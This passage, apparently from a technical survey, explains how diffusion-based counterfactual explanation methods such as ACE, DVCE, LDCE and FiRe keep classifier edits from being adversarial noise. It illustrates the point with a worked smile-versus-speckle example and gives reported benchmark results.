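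At σ = 1 the filter removes the speckle, but it also pulls the portrait halfway to the average face before the search has changed anything. It does the same to every other feature with that much variance. A diffusion model then fills in the lost detail at random. In this example, about 28% of its redrawings of the unedited portrait would be labelled "smiling", so a flipped label would be weak evidence about the edit. At σ = 0.1, redrawings of the unedited portrait would almost never get that label.

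Nobody knows the variances for real photographs, and Jeanneret and colleagues chose τ by trial. They wanted the filtered photograph to look like the original and to get the same label from the classifier. They settled on 5 of 50 steps for CelebA, 5 of 25 for larger portraits and for ImageNet, and 5 of 100 for street scenes. These criteria guard against adding too much noise, but they don't show whether there is enough noise to remove an attack, which can be judged only from the finished edits.

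Light noise also makes the edits more alike. When Jeanneret and colleagues produced several edits of the same photograph with different random noise, the average perceptual distance between the edits was 0.110. It was 0.213 for DiME, their earlier method, which uses more noise and adds the classifier's gradient during denoising. Some of DiME's variety came from changes to backgrounds that should have stayed the same.

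### The same filter as a defence

Security researchers had already put a diffusion model in front of a classifier to stop attacks. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a moderate amount of noise to every incoming image, denoise it, and then classify it. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence isn't tied to one type of attack.

They prove that more noise never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and attacked images. This divergence is a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. If someone shifted every portrait in the running example by (0.1, 0.3), the divergence between shifted and unshifted portraits would be 450 without noise, about 4.5 at σ = 0.1 and about 0.05 at σ = 1.

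A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this bound grows with the noise. Nie and colleagues therefore expected an intermediate noise level to work best, and on CIFAR-10 it did. As noise increased, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Accuracy under attack peaked at a noise level between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack, on a scale where 1 is pure noise.

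At a level of 0.1, their defence classified 70.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each value by up to 8 brightness levels. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.2%. But much of the protection depended on randomness. Accuracy under attack dropped to 39.9% with a denoising procedure that adds no fresh noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later evaluations found such defences weaker than first claimed.

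ACE's search is the attack that such a defence has to withstand, with gradients computed through the whole filter. A diffusion model and a classifier together form a neural network, which can have adversarial examples of its own. If small perturbations can get past the filter, some of ACE's edits may work partly through invisible changes. ACE also doesn't limit the size of the change, so it can make a visible edit and an invisible one at the same time.

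Even a flawless denoiser lets some invisible changes through. Suppose the speckle predicts smiling just as well as the mouth does, with class means of 0.01 and −0.01, so that the classifier's score is u + 100v. Backpropagating the score's gradient, (1, 100), through the best linear denoiser at σ = 0.1 turns it into about (1.5, 1.5). For an average unsmiling portrait, the shortest edit that flips the classification after denoising therefore contains about 0.5 each of smile and speckle. Denoising leaves the half-smile unchanged and reduces the added speckle to 0.01.

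With a weight of 100, that invisible speckle still adds 1 to the score. The half-smile adds 0.5, which alone would have left the score at −1. The filter can therefore hide the main cause of a flip when that cause is a faint pattern that is actually associated with the class.

### Faces, street scenes and ImageNet

Jeanneret and colleagues compared ACE mainly with DiME, on two sets of portraits and two sets of street scenes. Edits that barely change the original score well on the Fréchet Inception Distance, so they split each dataset in two, edited one half, compared it with the other half, and averaged the results over ten such splits. The table gives this corrected distance (lower is better) for ACE with the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of absolute changes, and with the ℓ2 distance.

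| Task | DiME | ACE, ℓ1 | ACE, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 4.89 | 3.97 | 4.56 |
| CelebA, age | 5.89 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling | 27.7 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 27.8 | 21.7 | 28.2 |
| BDD-OIA, drive on or slow down | 26.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| BDD100k, drive on or slow down | 11.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

ACE's smaller changes explain only part of its lead, since the correction is meant to remove that advantage. Without the correction, the gap on CelebA-HQ smiles is much larger, with DiME at 18.1 and ACE with ℓ1 at 3.2.

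On CelebA, the classifier gave the target label to 99.86% of the smile edits and 99.35% of the age edits. For CelebA-HQ, Jeanneret and colleagues report only that the rate was at least 95%. On the street scenes, it was 99.9% to 100% for ACE and about 91% for DiME. The smile edits on CelebA altered more than the mouth, changing an average of 2.94 facial attributes with ℓ1 and 3.72 with DiME.

Some edits show changes that people can act out, such as a frown that makes the classifier predict "old". Others would never occur in reality but are still informative. For example, ACE painted the colours of traffic lights onto buildings to switch the prediction between "drive on" and "slow down". This suggests that the classifier reacts to those colours even when they aren't part of a traffic light.

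ImageNet was much harder. Jeanneret and colleagues used ACE to turn animals into similar ones, in both directions, for three pairs. With ℓ1, the flip rate was 47% for zebras and sorrel horses, 77% for cheetahs and cougars, and 85% for Egyptian and Persian cats. With ℓ2, the rates were 81%, 95% and 97%. They attributed the difficulty to the number of cues that an ImageNet classifier combines, including the setting. Some zebras that became horses also acquired a stable-like background. The ℓ1 penalty favours few changes, so it may hold back edits that have to alter both the animal and its surroundings, which would fit its lower flip rates.

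ACE's success was just as uneven on other tasks. It flipped the classifier's output for 99% of the smile edits, 51% of the blond hair edits and 3.4% of the edits to images of squares. Blond hair covers a much larger area than a smile, and the squares task requires changing the brightness of the whole background. Bender and colleagues, who ran these tests, suggest that searches like ACE's get stuck where the classifier's output is flat or has a local minimum. The share of flips that carried over to an imitation of the classifier also varied widely between datasets. The rates near 100% were for smiles, ages and traffic lights, so we can't expect them for an arbitrary classifier.

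Later papers treat ACE as a strong method with known faults. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) found it to be the best of the existing methods but reported many unintended modifications in its portraits. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) applies the filter to models that predict a number instead of a class. Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE uses about 500 diffusion-model iterations per explanation and runs 3.6 times as fast as DiME. *FiRe* (2026) gives less weight to the speedup and describes more meaningful edits as ACE's main contribution.

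### Edits fitted to one filter

Jeanneret and colleagues also measured what each stage of ACE contributes. They passed the pre-explanations for the smile task through the diffusion model once more without a mask, using either the search's shortened schedule or the full one.

| Image | Flip rate | Fréchet distance | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 99.82% | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| Filtered, shortened schedule | 99.97% | 8.31 | 10.30 |
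| Filtered, full schedule | 93.37% | 2.64 | 4.61 |
| Finished ACE image, masked and repainted | 99.86% | 1.27 | 3.97 |

The pre-explanation flips the classifier without any filtering. In the running example, the edit (1.00, 0.03) likewise raises the unfiltered score from −1 to about 0.09. The edit still contains 3 standard deviations of speckle, which only the next pass through the denoiser removes. Jeanneret and colleagues also saw unrealistic artefacts in some pre-explanations and found that filtering removed them.

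The rate drops to 93.37% under the full schedule, so about one edit in fifteen stops working, even though the full schedule produces more realistic pictures than the shortened one. For age, the rate falls from 99.77% to 93.50%. Jeanneret and colleagues expected this because the search had fitted the edits to the shortened schedule.

Two explanations seem likely for the lost edits. Some may have only just crossed the decision boundary, so that any small difference between the filters undoes them. Others may rely on traces that the coarse schedule leaves in the picture and the finer one removes. These edits would look like a smile but contain an adversarial example against one particular combination of filter and classifier. New random noise is probably not the reason, because the shortened schedule also draws new noise and loses almost nothing. Stronger shrinking doesn't explain the losses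 either, at least in the Gaussian case, where both schedules shrink each direction equally on average.

ACE also repaints its images with the shortened schedule, so the 99.86% for finished images can't be used to estimate how many edits are of this kind. Anyone using ACE could check by running each edit through the full schedule, or through a diffusion model with different weights, and discarding the ones that fail. On these figures, that would remove about 7% of the edits. The check would catch patterns that get past only one denoiser, but not the speckle that goes with smiling in real portraits, because any denoiser that has learned what portraits look like will leave some of it in place.

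## Guiding the diffusion process with a corrected classifier gradient

ACE runs the diffusion model through all its denoising steps before each update of its search. Classifier guidance instead adds the target classifier's gradient to the denoising steps themselves, so the image gradually moves towards the target class. If that gradient is mostly noise, the guidance is too. Several methods therefore correct the gradient with a second model, but this makes it hard to tell which model a visible edit comes from.

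### The shifted mean

In an unguided step, a diffusion model draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. To favour images of class y, one can multiply the density of each candidate image x by p(y | x), the classifier's probability for the class. The product is no longer a normal distribution, which makes it slow to sample from. Dhariwal and Nichol got round this in 2021 by treating log p(y | x) as a straight line with slope g near the current image. For a single pixel value, the log density is then

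−(x − μ)² / (2Σ) + g·x + constant

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with the same variance and the mean

μ + Σ · g

Guidance shifts the mean of each step along the classifier's gradient, in proportion to that step's noise variance. Augustin and colleagues warn that the linear approximation works only if the function has little curvature, which is hard to verify once other terms are added to the classifier's.

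Dhariwal and Nichol guided diffusion with a classifier trained on noisy images. The classifier that needs explaining has usually been trained only on clean ones, and retraining it on noisy images would produce a different classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) applied guidance from a smile classifier directly to noisy versions of a small set of celebrity portraits. This flipped the classifier's prediction in 19.7% of cases, but noising and denoising the portraits without guidance already flipped it in 8.6%.

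### Getting a clean image for the classifier

DiME, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, gives the classifier a fully denoised image at every step. It first adds noise to the photograph up to level 60 of 200. At each level on the way down, it runs the unguided diffusion model to produce a clean image, computes the classification loss and a perceptual distance from the original on that image, and uses the gradient to guide one step. It then discards the clean image and repeats from the next level. The nested runs take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 network evaluations, consistent with the paper's figure of about 1,800. With this change, the flip rate on the same small set rose to 97.9%.

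DiME must still convert the gradient at the clean image into a gradient at the noisy one. Backpropagating through the nested run would do this exactly, but it took too much memory. DiME instead treats the added noise as fixed and divides the clean image's gradient by √ᾱ_t, the clean image's weight in the noisy mixture. This changes only the gradient's length, so in the running example the guidance points along (1, 3), and only the denoising that follows can remove the speckle. ACE backpropagates the gradient through the denoiser, which filters it.

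*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, which replaces the nested run with the one-step estimate of the clean image. It uses the gradient at that estimate in place of the gradient at the noisy image, again without backpropagating through the denoiser. Since the estimate approximates the average of the clean images that the nested run could produce, it varies less from step to step. But unless the classifier is linear, its gradient at this average image is not the average of its gradients at the individual images.

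Weng and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 portraits. Their comparison includes GMD, a general guidance method that uses the one-step estimate and backpropagates through the denoiser.

| Method | Clean image | Backpropagation through the denoiser | Time for 1,000 images | GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Full denoising at each step | No | 12 h 10 min | 1,600 |
| ACE, ℓ1 | Full denoising at each update | Yes | 2 h 18 min | 13,100 |
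| GMD | One-step estimate | Yes | 1 h 46 min | 4,200 |
| FastDiME | One-step estimate | No | 46 min | 1,600 |

The memory figures fit Jeanneret and colleagues' own account of DiME better than the one given by Weng and colleagues and later critics, who describe it as backpropagating through the whole diffusion process.

FastDiME flipped 99.0% of the smile labels, against 97.2% for DiME, though its corrected Fréchet distance was somewhat worse (6.13 against 4.89). On chest X-rays, its images were closer to real ones than DiME's. Weng and colleagues trace most of the failures, across methods, to the classifier. The diffusion process passes through images unlike anything in the training data, and if one of these happens to flip the classifier's prediction, the guidance stops, which can end the edit before any change is visible. One would expect this with cross-entropy, because its gradient shrinks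 towards zero as the classifier becomes confident.

*FiRe* (August 2026) works at a single noise level instead of descending through the noise levels. It mixes the photograph with noise once, at 60% image and 40% noise, and then adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts a sharp, clean image in a single step. The classifier's gradient passes back through this network to the noisy image, and the search stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85.

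In the running example, that mixture corresponds to noise of σ = 0.67, so at every update an ideal denoiser keeps 69% of the smile and 0.02% of the speckle. If the noise level instead falls during the search, the denoiser lets through more than half of the speckle once σ drops below 0.01. This may be part of why a fixed noise level helps. *FiRe* gives a different explanation, that heavy noise makes edits hard to localise and light noise leaves too little room for them.

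An ablation on smiles in larger portraits isolates the effect of fixed noise. With the same clean-image network and 15 steps, switching from falling noise to fixed noise raised the flip rate from 90.3% to 95.2% and lowered the corrected Fréchet distance from 42.2 to 30.2. Adding masks, adaptive step sizes and early stopping lowered the distance to 17.9, so fixed noise accounts for about half of the total reduction. At a noise level of 20%, only 87.3% of the answers flipped, and at 60% the pictures became less realistic.

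FiRe makes 1,000 smile edits in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time needed by *MaskDiME* (2026), a guided diffusion method that uses the classifier's gradients to choose where to edit. This timing excludes training the clean-image network, which took about 20 hours on four GPUs for the smaller portraits.

### A clean estimate that did not help

All three methods work on faces with an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, however, Augustin and colleagues found that images hardly changed when they guided a diffusion model with an ordinarily trained Swin transformer applied to one-step estimates of the clean image. A ladybird image reached a probability of 0.99 for the target class "weevil" without any meaningful change, and a ringlet butterfly reached only 0.47 for "monarch". When they replaced the Swin with a robust classifier, the same procedure produced the new insects and reached 1.00 for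 both.

Augustin and colleagues attribute these failures to the noisier gradients of non-robust classifiers. The running example suggests how such gradients could produce both kinds of failure. In a push along (1, 3), speckle accounts for 90% of the squared length. If later denoising erases the speckle, most of the push is lost and the picture stays as it was. If the speckle survives, the classifier's answer flips without a visible change to the picture. For a real ImageNet classifier, the share of speckle is probably far above 90%.

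These are only two example images, but *DocVCE* (2025), which makes counterfactual images of scanned documents, also reports that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples. It is less clear why ACE had more success with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. One plausible reason is that ACE measures the loss after the last denoising step. A change that later steps would erase doesn't lower that loss, but it can lower a loss measured on a one-step estimate made partway through denoising. ACE also repeats its search 50 times over the same few low noise levels. But the two experiments used different classifiers and searches, so they don't show that the number of denoising steps made the difference. FiRe works with one-step predictions, although only on faces and X-rays.

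### Projecting the robust gradient onto a cone

Augustin and colleagues responded by adding a robust classifier as a helper. Their method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), has three main parts. It starts halfway through the noising process, at level 100 of 200. Of the three starting points they tried, this was the best compromise between staying close to the original and leaving room for features of the new class.

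The method also fixes the strength of the guidance. Let a be the classifier's gradient, taken through the one-step estimate, and let b be the gradient of the ℓ1 distance between that estimate and the original photograph. DVCE rescales both to length 1 before combining them:

g = 0.1 · a/‖a‖ − 0.15 · b/‖b‖

new mean = μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · g

With the rescaling, the same two weights worked across images and classifiers instead of having to be chosen for each image. Rescaling should also keep the guidance from fading once the classifier is confident, a problem Weng and colleagues ran into later.

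For an ordinary classifier, DVCE replaces a with a compromise between two gradients. Write w for the target classifier's gradient, r for the robust classifier's, and α for the largest angle by which the compromise may depart from w. If r is already within α of w, DVCE uses r as it is. Otherwise it takes the part of r at right angles to w,

r⊥ = r − (r·w / ‖w‖²) · w

and builds the direction

d = cos α · w/‖w‖ + sin α · r⊥/‖r⊥‖

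which lies on the edge of a cone around w, on the side facing r. The projection of r onto the cone is (d·r)·d, but after rescaling only the direction matters.

A small step along d must raise the target classifier's score. Since r⊥ is at right angles to w, it drops out of the product w·d, which leaves ‖w‖ cos α. This is positive for any α below 90°. At 30°, the score rises 87% as fast as it would along w itself. (There is one exception. If r and w are more than 90° + α apart, d·r is negative and the formula as written points the wrong way. The nearest point of the cone is then zero.)

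Suppose a gradient of (1, 3) gets past the one-step estimate, which the Swin result suggests is possible, and the robust classifier's gradient is (1, 0). The angle between the two gradients is about 72°.

| α | Direction d | Step along d that raises s by 1 | Speckle, in standard deviations | Share of the rise due to speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.10, 0.30) | 30 | 90% |
| 30° | (0.75, 0.66) | (0.27, 0.24) | 24 | 73% |
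| 60° | (0.98, 0.20) | (0.62, 0.13) | 13 | 38% |
| 72° or more | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |

A 30° cone on its own would still produce a mostly invisible edit, so the diffusion model has to remove the speckle. At σ = 0.1, an ideal denoiser turns the 30° direction into about (0.74, 0.007), and an edit that raises s by 1 along this denoised direction contains 0.97 of smile and less than one standard deviation of speckle. The cone more than doubles the amount of smile in each push of fixed length, from 0.32 to 0.75, so that something visible is left after denoising.

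Augustin and colleagues used 30° throughout. They also tested angles between 1° and 50° on ConvNeXt, another ordinary ImageNet classifier. Angles up to 15° often produced no features of the target class, while angles of 30° or more produced them in every image they show. They chose 30° rather than a larger angle to stay close to the classifier they wanted to explain.

Their main comparison of image quality uses a robust ResNet-50 as the target classifier, because one of the rival methods, the direct pixel search of Boreiko and colleagues, works only on robust classifiers. DVCE needs no projection for a robust classifier, so this comparison does not test the cone. The other rival is Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that they adapted to the task. To keep unchanged photographs from scoring well on the Fréchet distance, they divided the ImageNet classes into two groups, edited images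 from one group into classes of the other, and compared the results with real photographs of the target group. Unedited photographs score 41.5 on this test. Twenty machine-learning researchers also judged edits of 44 image-and-target pairs.

| | DVCE | Pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean probability of the target class | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
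| Judged to add meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion looks best on realism partly because it sometimes left the animal unchanged. In one attempt to turn a siamang into a gorilla, 80% of the judges found the image realistic, but only 20% found the change meaningful. DVCE made larger changes than the pixel search but produced better pictures. These results are good evidence for the diffusion model, the late start and the rescaled gradients, while the evidence for the cone consists of example images.

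### What the robust classifier adds

At 30°, the target classifier's gradient makes up 75% of the squared length of d, and the robust classifier's makes up the other 25%. In the running example, however, most of the change a viewer can see comes from the robust classifier. Its gradient contributes 0.47 of the 0.75 of smile, while the target classifier's contributes 0.27.

The helper's part is perpendicular to w by construction, so to a first approximation it does not affect the target classifier's score. This does no harm in the running example, because the added part, along (0.95, −0.32), replaces speckle with smile, and the classifier does respond to smiles. But suppose the target classifier did not use the mouth and computed s = 3v. Its gradient would be (0, 3), and the 30° direction would be (0.5, 0.87). Each small step would still raise the score, as the proof shows, but only through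 the speckle. It would also add a smile that the classifier doesn't use. If enough speckle survived the denoising to change the classifier's decision, viewers would wrongly attribute the change to the smile.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) believe that something like this happens. Their paper, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, describes DVCE's counterfactuals as "confounded by the auxiliary model". *CoLa-DCE* (2024) raises the same objection more cautiously, saying that the robust classifier may have induced the features.

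Augustin and colleagues have some evidence against this. They combined three ordinary classifiers with three robust helpers on two photographs, and changing the helper altered the result about as little as changing the random seed. This shows that the edits do not depend on features specific to one helper. It can't rule out a contribution that all three share, and robust classifiers for the same ImageNet classes are likely to have much in common.

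A better test case is the "granny smith" text that Boreiko and colleagues traced to watermarks in the training photographs. The robust ResNet-50 added this text when it guided the edit alone, but the text did not appear when the model served as the helper for Swin and ConvNeXt. The cone evidently does not transfer everything the helper has learned. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the two classifiers rely less on the text because they were pretrained on a larger collection, but they say this needs a more detailed analysis. For some other shortcuts, such as the faces of anglers in edits towards "tench", a fish, the helper alone and the assisted classifiers sometimes produced similar images. The models may share the shortcut, or the helper may have supplied it.

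### Keeping only what the diffusion model agrees with

Augustin and colleagues hoped that someone would find a replacement for the cone, since robust classifiers can be hard to train. Farid and colleagues found one in the diffusion model. Many diffusion models accept a class name or a text description as an extra input. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

so the difference between the model's predictions with and without the description c shows which way to change an image to make it a better example of c. This difference acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier that nobody had to train separately.

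Their method, LDCE, runs in the compressed space of an autoencoder, where a diffusion model works on a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder fills in the fine detail. Compression alone was no protection. When Farid and colleagues ran a plain gradient search in this space, the changes were still imperceptible. Adding the diffusion model helped, and a consensus filter then removes more of the static. At every step the filter

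1. computes the target classifier's gradient, using a decoded one-step estimate of the clean image;
2. computes the diffusion model's own direction for the target class;
3. cuts both into non-overlapping patches and measures the angle between them in each patch;
4. keeps the target classifier's gradient where the angle is at most a threshold γ, and sets it to zero elsewhere.

LDCE then rescales what remains and uses it for guidance, along with a distance term.

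The filter works well when the meaningful change is local. In the running example, if we treat the pixels as the compressed values and the 5,400 values around the mouth as one patch, that patch contains the whole smile but only 2.7% of the speckle's squared length. The classifier's gradient in the patch has a smile part of length 1 and a speckle part of length 0.5, which puts it about 26° from a pure smile, so the filter keeps it at any threshold above that angle. Everywhere else the gradient is all speckle, at nearly 90° to anything the diffusion model associates with smiling, and the filter removes it. When a step along the filtered gradient raises the score by 1, the smile contributes 0.80 and the speckle left in the patch contributes 0.20, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 without the filter.

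LDCE's helper has less influence on the edit than DVCE's. A patch that passes the filter keeps the target classifier's gradient unchanged, and the denoising uses the prediction made without a class description. The class direction only selects which patches pass and sets the scale of the guidance. If the target classifier ignored the mouth and used only the speckle, the filter would reject nearly every patch. LDCE would then mostly fail to flip the classifier's answer, which is more informative than a false explanation that draws an irrelevant smile.

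But selection can also hide a shortcut. The earlier classifier that relies on a photo agency's watermark has the score 0.2·u + 2·m − 1. Nothing would lead a general text-to-image model to associate the word "smiling" with a mark in the corner, so the two gradients would differ there and the filter would probably remove the evidence of the shortcut. Only the weak response to the mouth would remain, and it could flip the answer only at u = 5, a grin far beyond any in a real portrait. A diffusion model trained on the agency's own pictures might have learned the same association, in which case the filter would keep the watermark. Whether LDCE can reveal a shortcut therefore depends partly on whether the diffusion model has learned it too.

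### Pruning the gradient by place

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) filters the gradient by location rather than direction. It uses ScoreCAM, which produces a heat map of the regions supporting a classifier's answer, to find what matters for the photograph's original class. It then sets the gradient to zero wherever the heat map is below 0.5. The rest of the method resembles ACE, with 5 of 50 denoising steps per update, but it works in the compressed space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

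Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full gradient, so following it still lowers the loss. If p is the gradient g with some entries set to zero, then p·g = ‖p‖², which is positive unless every entry of p is zero. In the running example, a heat map that marked just the mouth would leave the same gradient as LDCE's filter, at about 69° to the full gradient. However, pruning keeps every direction inside the marked region, including adversarial ones. Luu and colleagues rely on the region being small to force larger changes, because the search can no longer add up tiny gains from all over the image.

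On the three pairs of animals that Jeanneret and colleagues used for ACE, the method flipped an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction in 98.5% to 100% of cases, compared with 81% to 97% for ACE's better setting. Each image took about 150 seconds, compared with 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE. A stricter heat-map threshold of 0.7 made the changes sparser but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95% on a sample of 100.

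Luu and colleagues avoid robust helpers because these can mislead people about where an explanation came from, but their own method is open to a similar objection. Stable Diffusion receives the target class as a text prompt, so the denoiser is prompted to draw a zebra while the classifier's gradient pushes a horse towards "zebra". ACE's diffusion model has no such prompt, so some of the improvement in flip rates may come from the prompt. The prompt's influence is limited, because the method uses only 5 of 50 steps and each round starts from values that only the classifier's gradient has updated. But that gradient passes back through the prompted denoiser, and this favours changes that help the denoiser draw the named animal.

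As a check, Luu and colleagues ran ScoreCAM on several finished edits and found that the regions supporting the new answer coincided with the changed features. This suggests that the classifier responds to what the viewer sees, at least in those examples. Like LDCE's filter, the heat map can miss a shortcut, but for a different reason. In a portrait without a watermark, nothing in the empty corner supports the answer "not smiling", so the method would never add a watermark there.

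One way to measure how much the prompt contributes is to repeat the edits with the prompt in place and the classifier's gradient switched off. In Jeanneret and colleagues' unguided run, a control of this kind for DiME, 8.6% of answers flipped. The share could be much higher with a prompt that names the target class, and those edits would reflect how Stable Diffusion represents a zebra more than how the classifier does.

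## Limiting how much of the image changes, and where

The heat map of Luu and colleagues restricts where the classifier's gradient can act. Many methods instead restrict the edit itself, with a penalty on its size, a smoothness requirement or a mask that sets which pixels may change. These limits are easy to add to almost any search, but few can distinguish a semantic edit, such as an added smile, from adversarial noise.

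### The choice of distance

In the running example, the score is u + 3v and has to rise by 1. The smallest change that achieves this depends on how we measure size. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes. We can measure either one in raw units or in standard deviations.

| Distance | Change along u | Change along v |
|---|---|---|
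| ℓ2, raw units | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| ℓ1, raw units | 0 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2, standard deviations | 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| ℓ1, standard deviations | 1 | 0 |

A preference for few changes makes things worse here. If we measure changes in raw units, the ℓ1 distance puts the whole change into the direction that raises the score fastest, so the edit is entirely invisible. A heavier penalty shortens the change but doesn't turn it towards the smile. Both distances favour the smile if we measure changes in standard deviations instead. That result depends on the standard deviations being 1 and 0.01, and using them means assuming which changes are meaningful.

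Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each change by how much that feature normally varies. In a photograph, the features are single pixel values, and each varies a great deal from one portrait to the next. The speckle is unusual only as a combination of all 196,608 values, so dividing pixel by pixel barely penalises it. A useful distance has to account for how pixel values vary together. Zaher and colleagues derive such a distance from the features of robust classifiers.

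The ℓ1 result also depends on counting u and v as the two quantities, as the table does. A real search counts pixel values. Suppose a full smile moves 5,400 values around the mouth by 50 brightness levels each. The largest gradients belong to the half of those values that the smile and the speckle change in the same direction. Moving about 1,400 of them to black or white is enough to flip the answer. The resulting edit is visible and in the right place, but it looks like a patch of dots.

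A distance penalty is more useful once something else has removed the speckle. With a denoiser in front of the classifier, at a noise level of σ = 0.1, the gradient becomes (0.99, 0.03), and the raw ℓ1 distance now gives (1.01, 0), which changes only the smile. Jeanneret and colleagues found that inside ACE, ℓ1 gave the most local edits, while ℓ2 gave broader ones that suit some classes better. However, ℓ1 didn't consistently change fewer facial attributes. On the larger portraits, smile edits changed 1.56 attributes on average with ℓ1 and 1.87 with ℓ2, but on the smaller ones ℓ1 changed slightly more.

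### Smooth and coarse changes

Adversarial speckle varies from pixel to pixel, so a search that can make only smooth changes has trouble producing it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) used this idea to find the smallest part of an image whose removal stops a classifier from recognising the object. The search adjusts a mask m, which leaves a pixel unchanged where m is 1 and blurs it most strongly where m is 0. The paper also tried replacing the pixels with a flat colour or noise.

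Without further limits, the search produced masks that exploited the network's quirks. One mask for a cup drew structured swirls along the rim. Another left a pole standing and added sharp artificial shapes to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi therefore changed the objective to

minimise over m: λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ‖∇m‖^β + average over small shifts of f_c(image edited with m)

The first term keeps the removed area small. The second is a total-variation penalty, which grows with the difference between neighbouring mask values and so discourages fine patterns. The last term is the classifier's score for the original class c, averaged over random shifts of a few pixels so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment. The mask is learned on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarged eightfold.

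Forcing an edit to be constant within each block of 8 by 8 pixels in each colour channel would weaken the speckle in the running example. If the speckle's signs are random, they mostly cancel within a block, leaving only 1/64 of its squared length and reducing its pull on the score from 3 to about 0.38. If the smile consists of broad patches that this coarse grid can represent, the speckle would account for 12% of the rise in the score instead of 90%.

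Real smiles also have sharp edges, such as the line between the lips and the teeth, and the grid would blur those too. The blurring matters less for Fong and Vedaldi, who remove evidence without drawing anything new. Their result shows what the classifier needs for its current answer, but not what an image with a different answer would look like.

### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, look for the problem in the network's depth. Each layer can enlarge the change it receives from the layer before, so a tiny change to the pixels can become a very large one at the output. They add a penalty on changes to the activations of selected layers:

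minimise over x′: (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ · Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the margin by which the original class leads all others, T is a negative target such as −2, and C_l(x) is the activity of layer l. The layers belong to the target classifier, so the penalty doesn't use a second model.

The penalty works if the network amplifies the speckle before the layers being penalised. Suppose a layer computes u and 30v, and the output adds the first to a tenth of the second, so the score is still u + 3v. If we penalise changes to these two activations equally, the best edit is about (0.99, 0.003). But if the layer passes u and v on unchanged and the output multiplies v by 3, the penalty is the same as plain pixel distance and the best edit is (0.1, 0.3) again.

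On photographs, the penalty made the changes match the object's position slightly better. Elliott and colleagues turned each perturbation into a heat map, drew a box around its largest bright area and compared the box with the object's true position in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With the best threshold for each method, the box missed in 46% of cases without the penalty and 43% with it. Multiplying the perturbation by the classifier's gradient lowered the error to 41%, compared with 44% for the best rival heat-map method.

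The perturbations were still imperceptible, however. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a limit on perceived image quality and also found that their changes fell in the regions that mattered for the decision, but that nobody could see them. Both papers call such perturbations semantic because of where they are, but a viewer needs a heat map to find them, and the heat map doesn't show what should change there.

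### Repainting inside a mask

A mask can also restrict a method that draws new content, as in ACE's repainting stage. The same procedure works with any mask m that equals 1 where the image may change and 0 elsewhere, and with or without guidance from the classifier. Before each denoising step, the method forms the composite

m · x_t + (1 − m) · x_t^orig

where x_t is the image in progress and x_t^orig is the equally noisy original. The noise levels have to match because the denoiser learned from evenly noisy images. If the pixels outside the mask must match the photograph exactly, the method copies them back at the end.

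In the running example, ACE derives its mask from a first edit of (1.00, 0.03). With the smile at 50 levels per value, the speckle is only a quarter of a level, far below ACE's threshold, so restoring the original pixels removes it everywhere except around the mouth. For smile edits, masking and repainting reduced the average number of facial attributes changed from 3.48 to 2.94.

### Edits confined to a chosen region

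A mask made after the edit records where the search happened to go. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue for choosing the region first. In their opening example, an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another kind of bird, by changing its head, its feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Nobody could tell which of these changes mattered. They instead look for realistic images x that satisfy two conditions:

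f assigns x to the target class, and (1 − R) · x = (1 − R) · x_orig

where R equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Their method, RCSB, uses a generative model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. It mixes noise into the region only, so the classifier always has intact surroundings to work with. At each step the method

1. estimates the clean image;
2. computes the classifier's gradient through that estimate;
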